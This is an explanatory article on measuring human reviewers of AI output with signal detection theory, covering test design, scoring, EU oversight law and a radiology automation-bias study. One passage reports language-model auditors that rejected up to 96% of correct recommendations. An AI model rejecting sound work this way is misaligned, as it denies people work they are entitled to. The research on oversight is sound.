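# Discernment versus blanket skepticism: judging how well experts review AI output

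## Two ways to catch a wrong AI output

Many organizations that use AI for consequential work have a person check its output before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which a program has marked suspect regions, or a lawyer goes through a contract that a language model drafted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept or reject an AI output, and how well the safeguard works depends on how good those decisions are.

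A reviewer can catch wrong AI outputs either by telling them from correct ones or by rejecting so many outputs that most of the wrong ones are included. The second way takes hardly any ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The obvious test of a reviewer is to plant wrong outputs and count how many the reviewer rejects, but this count doesn't distinguish between these two ways, and a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

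Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures discernment and the acceptance threshold separately. Discernment (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the ability to tell correct AI outputs from wrong ones. The acceptance threshold (c) is the general tendency to accept or reject outputs whatever their quality. A reviewer with a high threshold and little discernment shows blanket skepticism, rejecting correct and wrong outputs at similar rates.

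### The four outcomes of a review

An output is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Hit | Miss (under-reliance) |
| **Output is wrong** | False alarm (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

The names come from experiments in which a person answers yes or no when asked whether a signal is present. In the table, a correct output is the signal and accepting an output is the "yes", so accepting a wrong output counts as a false alarm, even though the reviewer did not flag a problem.

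Two rates describe the whole table. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. The reviewer therefore rejects a share 1 − F of the wrong outputs and a share 1 − H of the correct ones.

The test must include items from both rows. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a memory experiment in which a participant studies 25 faces and is then shown only those faces. A participant who answers "yes" every time scores 100%, but may have an excellent memory or none. A test containing only planted errors has the same defect because it gives no hit rate.

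As in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Automation bias, the tendency to favor an automated suggestion over one's own evidence, is one possible cause of over-reliance. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake unaided will also accept the wrong output, even without deferring to the AI.

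### Two curves and a cut-off

Suppose that every output gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is, somewhere on a line from "surely wrong" to "surely right". Correct outputs make a better impression on average, but impressions vary a lot, since some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones are fluent and plausible. If we plot how often each strength of impression occurs, separately for wrong and correct outputs, we get two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for correct outputs further to the right. The reviewer sets a cut-off on the line and accepts every output to the right of it.

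The hit rate is then the share of the "correct" curve to the right of the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the same share of the "wrong" curve. Both rates rise when the reviewer moves the cut-off to the left and fall when the reviewer moves it to the right. The reviewer can accept more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones only if the curves overlap less.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) work through an example in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The lower curve peaks at 0 and the upper curve at 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is at 0.5. The cut-off has 93.32% of the upper curve above it and 30.85% of the lower curve. The peaks are two standard deviations apart, so d′ is 2.00. The curves cross at 1, the neutral point, which favors neither answer. The cut-off is half a standard deviation below that point, so c is −0.50.

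Nobody can observe the curves inside a reviewer's head. What a tester can observe is H and F, and the function z works back from these to the curves. For a share p, z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Excel computes it with NORM.S.INV and the statistics language R with qnorm. The two measures are

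d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the example from Stanislaw and Todorov, z(0.9332) is 1.5 and z(0.3085) is −0.5, which gives the d′ of 2.00 and the c of −0.50. A d′ of zero means the reviewer accepts wrong outputs as readily as correct ones. A positive c means the reviewer leans toward rejecting, and a negative c means the reviewer leans toward accepting. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so if a reviewer has a perfect score on either row, that rate needs a small correction before the formulas work.

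Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the cut-off only if both curves are normal and equally wide. If one curve is wider, d′ will change when the reviewer merely becomes stricter. They consider equal width doubtful for some tasks. A tester needs graded confidence ratings to check it, because accept-or-reject data alone are not enough.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the theory's central idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation, such as the felt heaviness of a weight, is a noisy measurement that varies from one trial to the next. The modern version grew out of work on radar. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed it in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal detectors there, and the psychologist Spike Tanner applied it to human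 perception with John Swets and David Green. Swets later helped make the theory a standard tool in medical diagnostics, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*.

In 1949 L. H. Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov write that the profession found this disturbing and mysterious until it learned that the disagreement arose partly because radiologists were using different cut-offs for calling an image positive. Radiologists were then instructed to go through all the images with a lenient cut-off first, and then to review the positive ones with a strict cut-off.

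### Three reviewers

Take three imaginary reviewers and a batch of 100 AI outputs, of which 10 are wrong.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 10) | Good outputs rejected (of 90) | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 | 8 | 4.5 | 93.5% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 8 | 54 | 44% |
| C | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 | 2 | 4.5 | 87.5% |

A and B both catch 80% of errors, so they score the same on the obvious test, which contains only planted errors. But in catching those 8 errors, A also rejects about 5 good outputs, while B rejects 54. An output that A rejects has a 64% chance of being wrong, compared with 13% for one that B rejects, which is barely above the 10% error rate across all outputs. People who have to act on B's rejections, by redoing the work or calling a patient back, will soon learn to ignore them.

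C has the opposite fault and lets 8 of the 10 errors through. C accepts as much good work as A does, so a manager who counted only needless rejections would rate the two equally. C still has slightly more discernment than B, because C's rejection rate is four times as high for wrong outputs as for correct ones (20% against 5%), while B's is only a third higher (80% against 60%).

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, ranks A above B in this batch, but it doesn't show why, because it depends on both discernment and the threshold. Suppose B gets no better at telling right from wrong but relaxes to A's threshold of −0.40. The formulas then give a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 54%. B's accuracy rises from 44% to 73%, but B now catches fewer than 5 of the 10 errors, down from 8. A manager watching accuracy would record a large improvement, even though B's skill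 had not changed and B had become worse at catching errors, which was the purpose of the review.

Accuracy also depends on how many outputs in the batch are wrong. With 10 wrong outputs in 100, someone who accepts everything unread is right 90% of the time and beats C. With 50 wrong outputs in 100, B overtakes C, scoring 60% to C's 57.5%, although neither reviews any differently. On the theory's assumptions, d′ and c stay the same, because H and F each come from one row of the table. Accuracy can also differ between people with about the same d′. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a participant who gets 84% of both old and new faces right with one who recognizes 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognize half of the new ones. Their average scores are 84% and 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the cut-off.

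People deciding with AI advice can behave much like Reviewer B. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed ten datasets of such decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, and looked at cases where the person's own judgment conflicted with the AI's advice. On average, people adopted the advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, very close to Reviewer B's. The two rates cover only disagreements, where a reviewer has something to decide. Disagreements made up only about a third of all cases, and including the easy agreements would raise both H and F.

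### The theory as a framework for human oversight

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose treating human oversight of AI in these terms. Laws and ethical guidelines call for effective oversight, meaning oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system. Langer and colleagues argue that reliable error detection is crucial to this, and that signal detection theory is a promising way to study what helps or hinders it. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from response bias, which is the tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. Berger and colleagues took their model of advice-taking from this work.

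Langer and colleagues use "error" to cover both inaccuracy, such as a wrong classification, and unfairness. The theory applies directly to inaccuracy, but for unfairness someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Without a standard, there is no fact about which row of the table of four outcomes an output belongs in, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate. The same difficulty arises wherever experts disagree about the right answer.

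Langer and colleagues hold that features of the task, the system and the person can each affect both sensitivity and response bias. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task, argue that overseers need access to relevant cues, such as valid confidence estimates or discrepancies with an outside benchmark. Overseers may miss a cue because of a poor interface, too little time, declining attention or a lack of training. They may also misread a cue they notice because of their prior beliefs, their experience or the perceived downsides of errors and of intervening.

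In terms of the two curves, hidden cues and rushed viewing should mostly reduce discernment, because they make correct and wrong outputs look more alike. Perceived consequences should mostly move the cut-off. A doctor who expects blame for overruling the software has a reason to accept more of its suggestions, good and bad alike. Prior beliefs can affect either discernment or the cut-off. A belief that "this system is usually right" shifts the cut-off, while a belief that "this system fails on images from the old scanner" can improve discernment if it is true. Training can also affect either, depending on its content. A course that only warns reviewers that AI makes mistakes gives them a reason to reject more outputs but doesn't help them choose which ones.

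### When the wrong output is the signal

Langer and colleagues define response bias as a tendency to report errors, which makes the error the signal. This is a natural choice if review means looking for errors, but it reverses some of the terms, so that rejecting a wrong output is a hit and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm.

The new hit rate is 1 − F and the new false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Because the normal curve is symmetrical, z(1 − p) = −z(p). The new d′ is therefore −z(F) + z(H), the same as before, and the new c is ½[z(H) + z(F)], the old c with its sign reversed. The same behavior gives Reviewer B a c of 0.55 when correct outputs are the signal and −0.55 when wrong outputs are.

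Studies differ in what they count as a hit, so readers have to check this before comparing results. Berger and colleagues count the acceptance of correct advice as the hit, so a negative c in their results means a lean toward accepting. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, count the rejection of a flawed recommendation as the hit, so a negative c means a lean toward rejecting. Their reviewers were five language models, which audited recommendations that came with more or less detailed accounts of how another AI had supposedly checked its work. The share of errors caught stayed between 99.3% and 100%, but as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Chen and colleagues call these rejections false alarms, but under Berger and colleagues' convention they would be misses.

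The formulas also contain smaller traps. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science prints the formula for c without its minus sign, although its own text describes a lenient participant as having a c of −1. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* gives d′ as z(F) − z(H), which is correct there because it takes z from the right-hand tail of the curve instead of the left. A reader can guard against both traps by testing the formulas on a reviewer who accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. The d′ should be about 2.5, and the sign of c should indicate a lean toward accepting.

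### Judging the output and judging the case

Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but in medicine the word means something else. Diagnostic sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or test identifies as diseased, and diagnostic specificity is the share of healthy cases identified as healthy. Because diagnostic sensitivity is a single rate, a radiologist can raise it to 100% by calling every patient ill.

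Combining the two diagnostic rates gives a d′ that measures a different ability. Here the rows of the table are "cancer" and "no cancer", and task d′ measures how well a person tells them apart. *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, from the Psychonomic Society, describes an experiment of this type by Melina Kunar, Giovanni Montana and Derrick Watson. More than 600 people without medical training looked for cancer in mammograms. Most of them used software that marked suspicious areas and was right in 33%, 66% or 83% of trials. Participants with more accurate software had a higher task d′. Those who learned how accurate the software was had a lower task d′ and leaned further toward answering "cancer".

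A higher task d′ does not show that people have become better at judging the AI. A reader who copies every answer from an AI that gets 90% of the cancers and 90% of the healthy cases right has an excellent task d′ of 2.56, but no discernment, because the reader accepts the wrong answers along with the correct ones. To measure discernment, researchers have to sort the same cases by whether the AI was right, then check how often the reader accepted its answer in each group. Many studies of AI in medicine publish only the diagnostic rates, which are not enough to do this.

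Task d′ still helps show what expertise improves. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with different kinds of AI help or none. Overall accuracy and task d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold (c) did. People who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people who worked alone. Participants who knew more about this kind of task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to c.

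Benk and Miller's conclusion that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices goes further than their result. All the participants were laypeople, though some knew more about word puzzles than others. The more knowledgeable participants set the same threshold on average, but that doesn't show that a recommendation moves their threshold just as far. The experiment does support a more modest suspicion, that knowing a subject well may improve a person's judgment of the cases without making them less susceptible to an interface's influence.

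## Setting up a test of a reviewer

To calculate d′ and c, a tester needs a set of AI outputs sorted into correct and wrong, and a record of which ones the reviewer accepted. Both are easy to get wrong. A faulty answer key, or a remark about how accurate the AI is, can change a reviewer's score even when their skill has not changed.

### The answer key

The tester first decides what counts as a correct output and who settles doubtful cases. The best standard is one that neither the AI nor the reviewers influenced. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, the standard was laboratory examination of the tissue for colonoscopy cases, and whether the person was arrested again within three years of release for predictions about offenders. Where no such standard exists, a panel of experts can decide, provided its members see neither the AI's output nor the reviewers' decisions.

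The tester also needs a rule for scoring unclear outputs. In one of the datasets, people judged news headlines with help from ChatGPT 3.5, which was unsure about 65% of the true ones. Berger and colleagues followed the original researchers in counting "unsure" as wrong, which puts the model's accuracy at 52%. Leaving those answers out would raise it to roughly 80%. Either rule is defensible, but the tester has to choose one before seeing the results.

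### Choosing the outputs

The batch needs both correct and wrong outputs. The wrong ones are best taken from mistakes the AI really made, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 7 of them used a simulated AI. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22, so a tester who wants to know how radiologists or lawyers review AI output has to recruit them.

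The kind of error matters as well, since a d′ measured on one system's errors may not hold for another's. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which do not. They argue that if all errors are random, people should always follow an AI that is more accurate than they are and never follow one that is less accurate. This goes too far for a reviewer who can work out the answer independently. An arithmetic slip, for example, follows no pattern, but a reviewer can find it by redoing the sum.

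AI also tends to make more errors on hard cases, so a reviewer who rejects whatever looks difficult may score well without examining the output. To rule this out, the tester can prepare a correct and a wrong output for each case and show each reviewer only one of them. If the test is meant to predict performance at work, where difficulty is a useful warning sign, the natural mix of cases and errors is better.

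Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of control to an on-screen cue in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement did not predict accuracy for these cars, so the cue lowered participants' threshold for accepting advice without improving their discernment.

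### Recording the reviewer's own judgment

If a reviewer accepts a correct output, the tester cannot tell whether the reviewer evaluated it or had already reached the same answer. Recording the reviewer's own judgment before they see the output helps to separate the two. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and then answered again.

However, asking reviewers for a first answer can change the review. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half gave their own classification before seeing the AI's. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three sets of ten. Overall the two groups did about equally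 well, but in the last ten recordings those who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. A tester who asks for first answers only to help with scoring may therefore be testing a different process from the one in use.

Alternatively, reviewers can judge the cases with and without AI advice in separate sessions. In the colonoscopy study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips without AI advice, then diagnosed them again with it at least two weeks later. This gap, called a washout period, gives people time to forget the cases. Ideally, half the reviewers have the AI in their first session, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the advice.

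Separate sessions add noise, because people do not always give the same answer twice. A reviewer who changes 10% of yes-or-no answers on a second reading without advice will seem to adopt the AI's answer in about 10% of disagreements. If the reviewer is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, they will also seem to have some discernment. Having reviewers repeat a few cases without advice shows how large this effect is.

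Some studies have no first judgments. For four of their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues instead estimated how often people switched by comparing those who received advice with a control group who did not. This method gives rates for a group but not for any individual.

### What the reviewer should know

Reviewers should not know how many outputs in the batch are wrong. Someone who knows that 12 of 40 are wrong can adjust their cut-off until they have rejected about 12. Feedback after each item reveals the same information. Reviewers should know as much about the AI as they would at work.

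Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its last ten outputs were all wrong, but only 12.5% of participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that it had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly. The researchers suspect that the 96% figure encouraged overconfidence in the system, but the experiment cannot confirm this because every participant saw the figure.

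Participants accepted 42% of the wrong answers in that last block. The block contained no correct answers, so it has no hit rate, and the rejections could reflect either discernment or general skepticism.

### Scoring all outputs or only disagreements

Once the tester has the reviewer's first judgments, the main choice is whether to score every AI output or only those that contradict these judgments. Suppose a reviewer gets 90% of yes-or-no cases right unaided and ignores the AI completely. The reviewer's final answers will match 90% of the AI's correct outputs and 10% of its wrong ones. Scoring every output would give this reviewer a d′ of 2.56, even though they never evaluated any advice. If the tester scores only the disagreements, the reviewer accepts none of the outputs, right or wrong, and so shows no discernment.

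For this reason, Schemmer and colleagues propose scoring only disagreements. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) likewise hold in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that reliance cannot be inferred when the person and the AI already agree. The two methods compare as follows for a task with two possible answers.

| First judgment | AI output | Final answer | All outputs | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
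| Wrong | Correct | Switches to AI's | Hit | Hit (correct AI reliance) |
| Wrong | Correct | Keeps own | Miss | Miss (incorrect self-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own | Correct rejection | Correct rejection (correct self-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to AI's | False alarm | False alarm (incorrect AI reliance) |
| Right | Correct | Keeps own | Hit | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps own | False alarm | Left out |

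The table omits the unusual cases where a reviewer abandons an answer the AI has just confirmed. With three or more possible answers, the reviewer and the AI can also give different wrong answers, and the tester needs a rule for those cases.

Many studies report two measures based on switching. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct, contradicting outputs that the person adopts, so it equals H on disagreements. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong, contradicting outputs that the person resists, so it equals 1 − F. If the two add up to 1, then H equals F and d′ is zero. For example, someone with a relative self-reliance of 90% and a relative AI reliance of 10% rejects 90% of contradicting outputs, whether they are correct or wrong. For Berger and colleagues' participants, the sum was 1.14 (34% plus 80%), which indicates only a little discernment.

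*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also reports accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of disagreements that end in a correct answer. For Berger and colleagues' participants, this is about 52%. Like overall accuracy, it depends on the mix of cases. These participants usually kept their own answer, so the figure would rise if more of the advice that contradicted them were wrong.

Scoring all outputs instead of only disagreements can change whether a reviewer appears to lean toward accepting or rejecting. Berger and colleagues report that the AI was correct in 77% of cases. It contradicted the person correctly in 21% of cases and wrongly in 13%. If people kept every answer that the AI agreed with, as Berger and colleagues assume, then H over all outputs was about 82% and F about 55%. That gives a d′ of 0.79 and a c of −0.52, which indicates a lean toward accepting. On disagreements alone,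 the same people had a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, which indicates a lean toward rejecting.

Disagreement-only scoring has two drawbacks. First, it leaves out the errors that the reviewer shares with the AI, which on these figures were about 4 in 10 of the AI's errors. These are the most likely to go uncorrected, because nobody objects to them. Second, it gives each reviewer a different test. In a yes-or-no task, H comes only from cases that the reviewer first got wrong, and for a strong reviewer these are mostly the hardest ones. An expert could therefore have a lower H than a novice without being worse at judging advice.

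An organization that wants to know how many errors get past its reviewers should score all outputs, since it makes no difference to a patient whether the doctor caught the AI's error by evaluating its output or by ignoring it. A researcher who wants to know how well people use advice should score only the cases where a person's first judgment differed from the AI's. Once the first judgments are recorded, reporting both scores takes almost no extra work.

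### How precise one reviewer's score is

H and F are estimates from a limited number of items, and d′ inherits the error in both. With n₁ correct and n₂ wrong outputs, the standard error of d′ is approximately

SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H) / (n₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ φ(z(F))²) ]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Each term takes the sampling error of a rate and converts it to the z scale.

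A reviewer with an H of 0.82 and an F of 0.45 on a test with 28 correct and 12 wrong outputs has a d′ of 1.04. The correct outputs contribute 0.077 to the sum under the square root and the wrong ones 0.132, so the standard error is about 0.46. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.93, or from almost no discernment to a lot. The d′ values of two reviewers would have to differ by about 1.3 before the tester could be confident that one reviewer was better. The standard error of c is half as large, about 0.23, so the test measures the threshold more precisely than it measures discernment.

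Making half of the 40 items wrong would reduce the standard error of d′ only to 0.43. Getting it down to 0.2 would take about 190 items, again with half of them wrong. Errors are usually much rarer than that in real work, and their rarity may change how people review. Scoring only disagreements would raise the standard error to nearly 0.8, because at Berger and colleagues' rates, 40 items would produce about 8 disagreements with correct advice and 5 with wrong advice.

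Small tests are also more likely to produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, which need correcting. The usual log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applied it to extreme rates when measuring how well people told AI teammates from human ones. A reviewer who accepts none of 12 wrong outputs gets an F of 0.5/13, or 3.8%, instead of 0. If the reviewer also accepts all 28 correct outputs, H is 28.5/29, or 98.3%, and d′ is 3.88, the highest score this test allows. A reviewer who made no mistakes on a longer test would score higher, so testers should report the number of items and apply the correction to all reviewers, not only those with extreme rates.

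### Pooling reviewers

Testing more people helps, but averaging their rates before calculating d′ can underestimate it. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one is strict (c = 1) and the other lenient (c = −1). Their hit rates are 50% and 98%, and their false-alarm rates are 2% and 50%. The average rates, 74% and 26%, give a d′ of only 1.28. Berger and colleagues averaged participants' rates within each dataset, so their figures may understate how discerning a typical participant was.

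A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating each reviewer and the group together. In its simplest form, the model for each decision is

z(probability of accepting) = d′ × x − c

where x is ½ for a correct output and −½ for a wrong one. Each reviewer has their own d′ and c, and the model assumes that these vary around a group average. It pulls uncertain individual scores toward that average. For example, if the group averages 1.0, true d′ varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.4, and each score has a standard error of 0.46, then the best estimate for someone who scored 2.0 is about 1.4. Without this adjustment, the top scorers on a short test would usually look less impressive on a second one, through regression to the mean.

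The statistical model should also include a term for each case, since some wrong outputs fool almost everyone. Twenty reviewers judging the same 12 errors make 240 decisions, but the tester has still sampled only 12 errors.

### When the assumptions fail

Assuming that the curves are equally wide can matter a good deal. Suppose the curve for wrong outputs has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, and the peaks are 2 apart. With a lenient cut-off, 0.5 above the peak for wrong outputs, d′ is 1.83. If a warning only makes the reviewer stricter, moving the cut-off to 2 above that peak, d′ drops to 1.33, and a tester might conclude that the warning had damaged the reviewer's skill.

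If reviewers rate their confidence in each output, from "surely wrong" to "surely right", the tester can treat each step on the scale as a cut-off, calculate H and F for each, and plot z(H) against z(F). Equal widths give a straight line with a slope of 1. If the slope, s, is clearly different, the tester can replace d′ with

dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s z(F)]

which in this example is 1.57 at both cut-offs.

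The theory also assumes that the reviewer's evidence falls on a single line from bad to good, which is doubtful when outputs can fail in unrelated ways. A reviewer may catch nearly every wrong drug dose but miss most omitted diagnoses, and a single d′ would not accurately describe how well they detect either type of error. The tester can check for this by labeling the type of each error in advance and calculating F separately for each type, although that requires enough errors of every type.

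Mistakes in the answer key usually lower d′. Reviewer A from the earlier example accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. If 10% of the labels in each row are wrong, A's measured rates become 87.5% and 27.5%, and d′ falls from 2.49 to 1.75. When the strongest reviewers all disagree with the key on an item, the key may be wrong. The tester should send such items to independent experts. Deleting them would inflate the scores, because some will be real errors that they all missed.

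Finally, using a single c means assuming that the reviewer's threshold stays constant. If a reviewer becomes stricter halfway through, pooling the two halves lowers d′ in the same way as averaging a strict and a lenient reviewer. Presenting the items in random order and comparing the halves will show whether the threshold shifted.

### Testing whether legally required oversight works

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) interprets effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so it can be measured. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, wrote that there was no general assessment of how reliable human overseers are. He warned that oversight gives a false sense of security if people systematically fail at it.

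*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor can go through a checklist, asking for example whether the overseer has learned about the tendency to overtrust AI and whether there is a stop button. Researchers can instead have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they detect errors, step in when necessary and override bad decisions correctly. Checklists are cheap, but an auditor using one may certify oversight that doesn't work. Experiments measure effectiveness, but they need specialists, and the results may not carry over to another setting. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

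Those checklist examples don't measure H or F, but an experiment can. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of over-reliance, but doesn't mention the opposite fault of rejecting correct outputs. Needless rejections can also harm patients or applicants, so a sound test would set a minimum for H as well as a maximum for F.

Even showing that F is below a given limit takes many test items. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer accepts fewer than 20% of wrong outputs, a tester needs at least 14 wrong outputs, and the reviewer must reject all of them. For a limit of 5%, the tester needs at least 59.

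Regulators would also have to say what counts as success. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible criteria: that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than the person alone. When the AI was 90% accurate, their participants got only 81% right with its help, so they failed the first. As the AI deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working unaided, so they failed the second. Both criteria concern accuracy, so a tester would still need H and F to tell whether a failure came from discernment or from the threshold.

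Oversight of fairness is especially hard to test because, as Langer, Lazar and Baum point out, definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organization can always justify its choices afterwards. How often to repeat a test is also unsettled. An update to the AI can change the kinds of errors it makes, and new staff may review differently from the people who took the test.

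## When the AI is wrong: radiologists who followed incorrect suggestions

Few published experiments meet all of these conditions, but several in radiology have tested practicing doctors on a mix of correct and wrong AI output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

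The radiologists gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Doctors use its categories, which run from normal to highly suspicious, to decide what to do next. Eleven of the radiologists were inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and 5 very experienced, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports that these groups averaged 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years of experience, respectively.

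All three groups of radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for the moderately experienced, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the very experienced. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' score for this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

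### Converting the ratings into d′ and c

The published results are percentages of correct ratings, so the d′ and c below are a recalculation, not figures from Dratsch and colleagues.

When the AI's suggestion is correct, a correct rating is one that matches it, so the hit rate H for the inexperienced group is 79.7%. When the suggestion is wrong, a correct rating shows that the reader rejected it, but an incorrect rating doesn't prove that the reader accepted it, so the false-alarm rate F requires an assumption. We assume for now that every incorrect rating followed the AI, which makes F for the same group 100% − 19.8%, or 80.2%. Since z(0.797) is 0.83 and z(0.802) is 0.85, d′ is 0.83 − 0.85 = −0.02, and c is −½(0.83 + 0.85) = −0.84. The same steps give the other two rows.

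| Group | H | F (maximum) | z(H) | z(F) | d′ (minimum) | c (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 80.2% | 0.83 | 0.85 | −0.02 | −0.84 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 75.2% | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.21 | −0.78 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 54.5% | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.81 | −0.52 |

Taken at face value, the results show that every group tended to accept the AI's suggestions, with inexperienced readers accepting wrong suggestions as readily as correct ones and very experienced readers still accepting more than half of the wrong ones.

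All three groups accepted correct suggestions at almost the same rate (H), but the more experienced readers accepted fewer wrong ones (F). This points to better discernment, because a stricter cut-off alone would have lowered both rates. The rise in c is mostly a by-product of the same change. Because c is the cut-off's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, it rises when the curve for wrong suggestions moves left, even if the reader accepts the same share of correct ones.

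The d′ values are minimums because BI-RADS has more than two categories. If the right category is 2 and the AI suggests 4, a reader who answers 3 is wrong but has not accepted the AI's answer. The table counts that rating as an acceptance, which makes F too high and both d′ and c too low. If readers chose a third category for 10% of the wrong suggestions, d′ would be 0.30 for the inexperienced group and 1.07 for the very experienced group, and c would be −0.68 and −0.39, respectively. Even when the AI was correct, about one rating in five differed from its suggestion, so readers did not copy every suggestion.

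Averaging the readers' rates before converting them to d′ can also lower the result, but the effect here is probably small. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced readers' scores had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Each reader saw only 12 wrong suggestions, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. Most of the spread is therefore noise, and there is little evidence of a mix of strict and lenient readers.

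The choice of cases matters more, because the wrong suggestions came with only 12 of the mammograms. If these were harder than the rest, readers would have made more mistakes on them anyway. Comparing the groups is safer than relying on any one group's d′, because all three groups saw the same images with the same suggestions.

The experiment also had no unaided baseline, and its results only compare readings with a correct suggestion to readings with a wrong one. The 60-point gap in the inexperienced group therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. If these readers would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, each effect would account for about 30 points. Studies with a baseline, such as Bernstein and colleagues' *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* on chest X-rays, do find that wrong suggestions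 cause harm.

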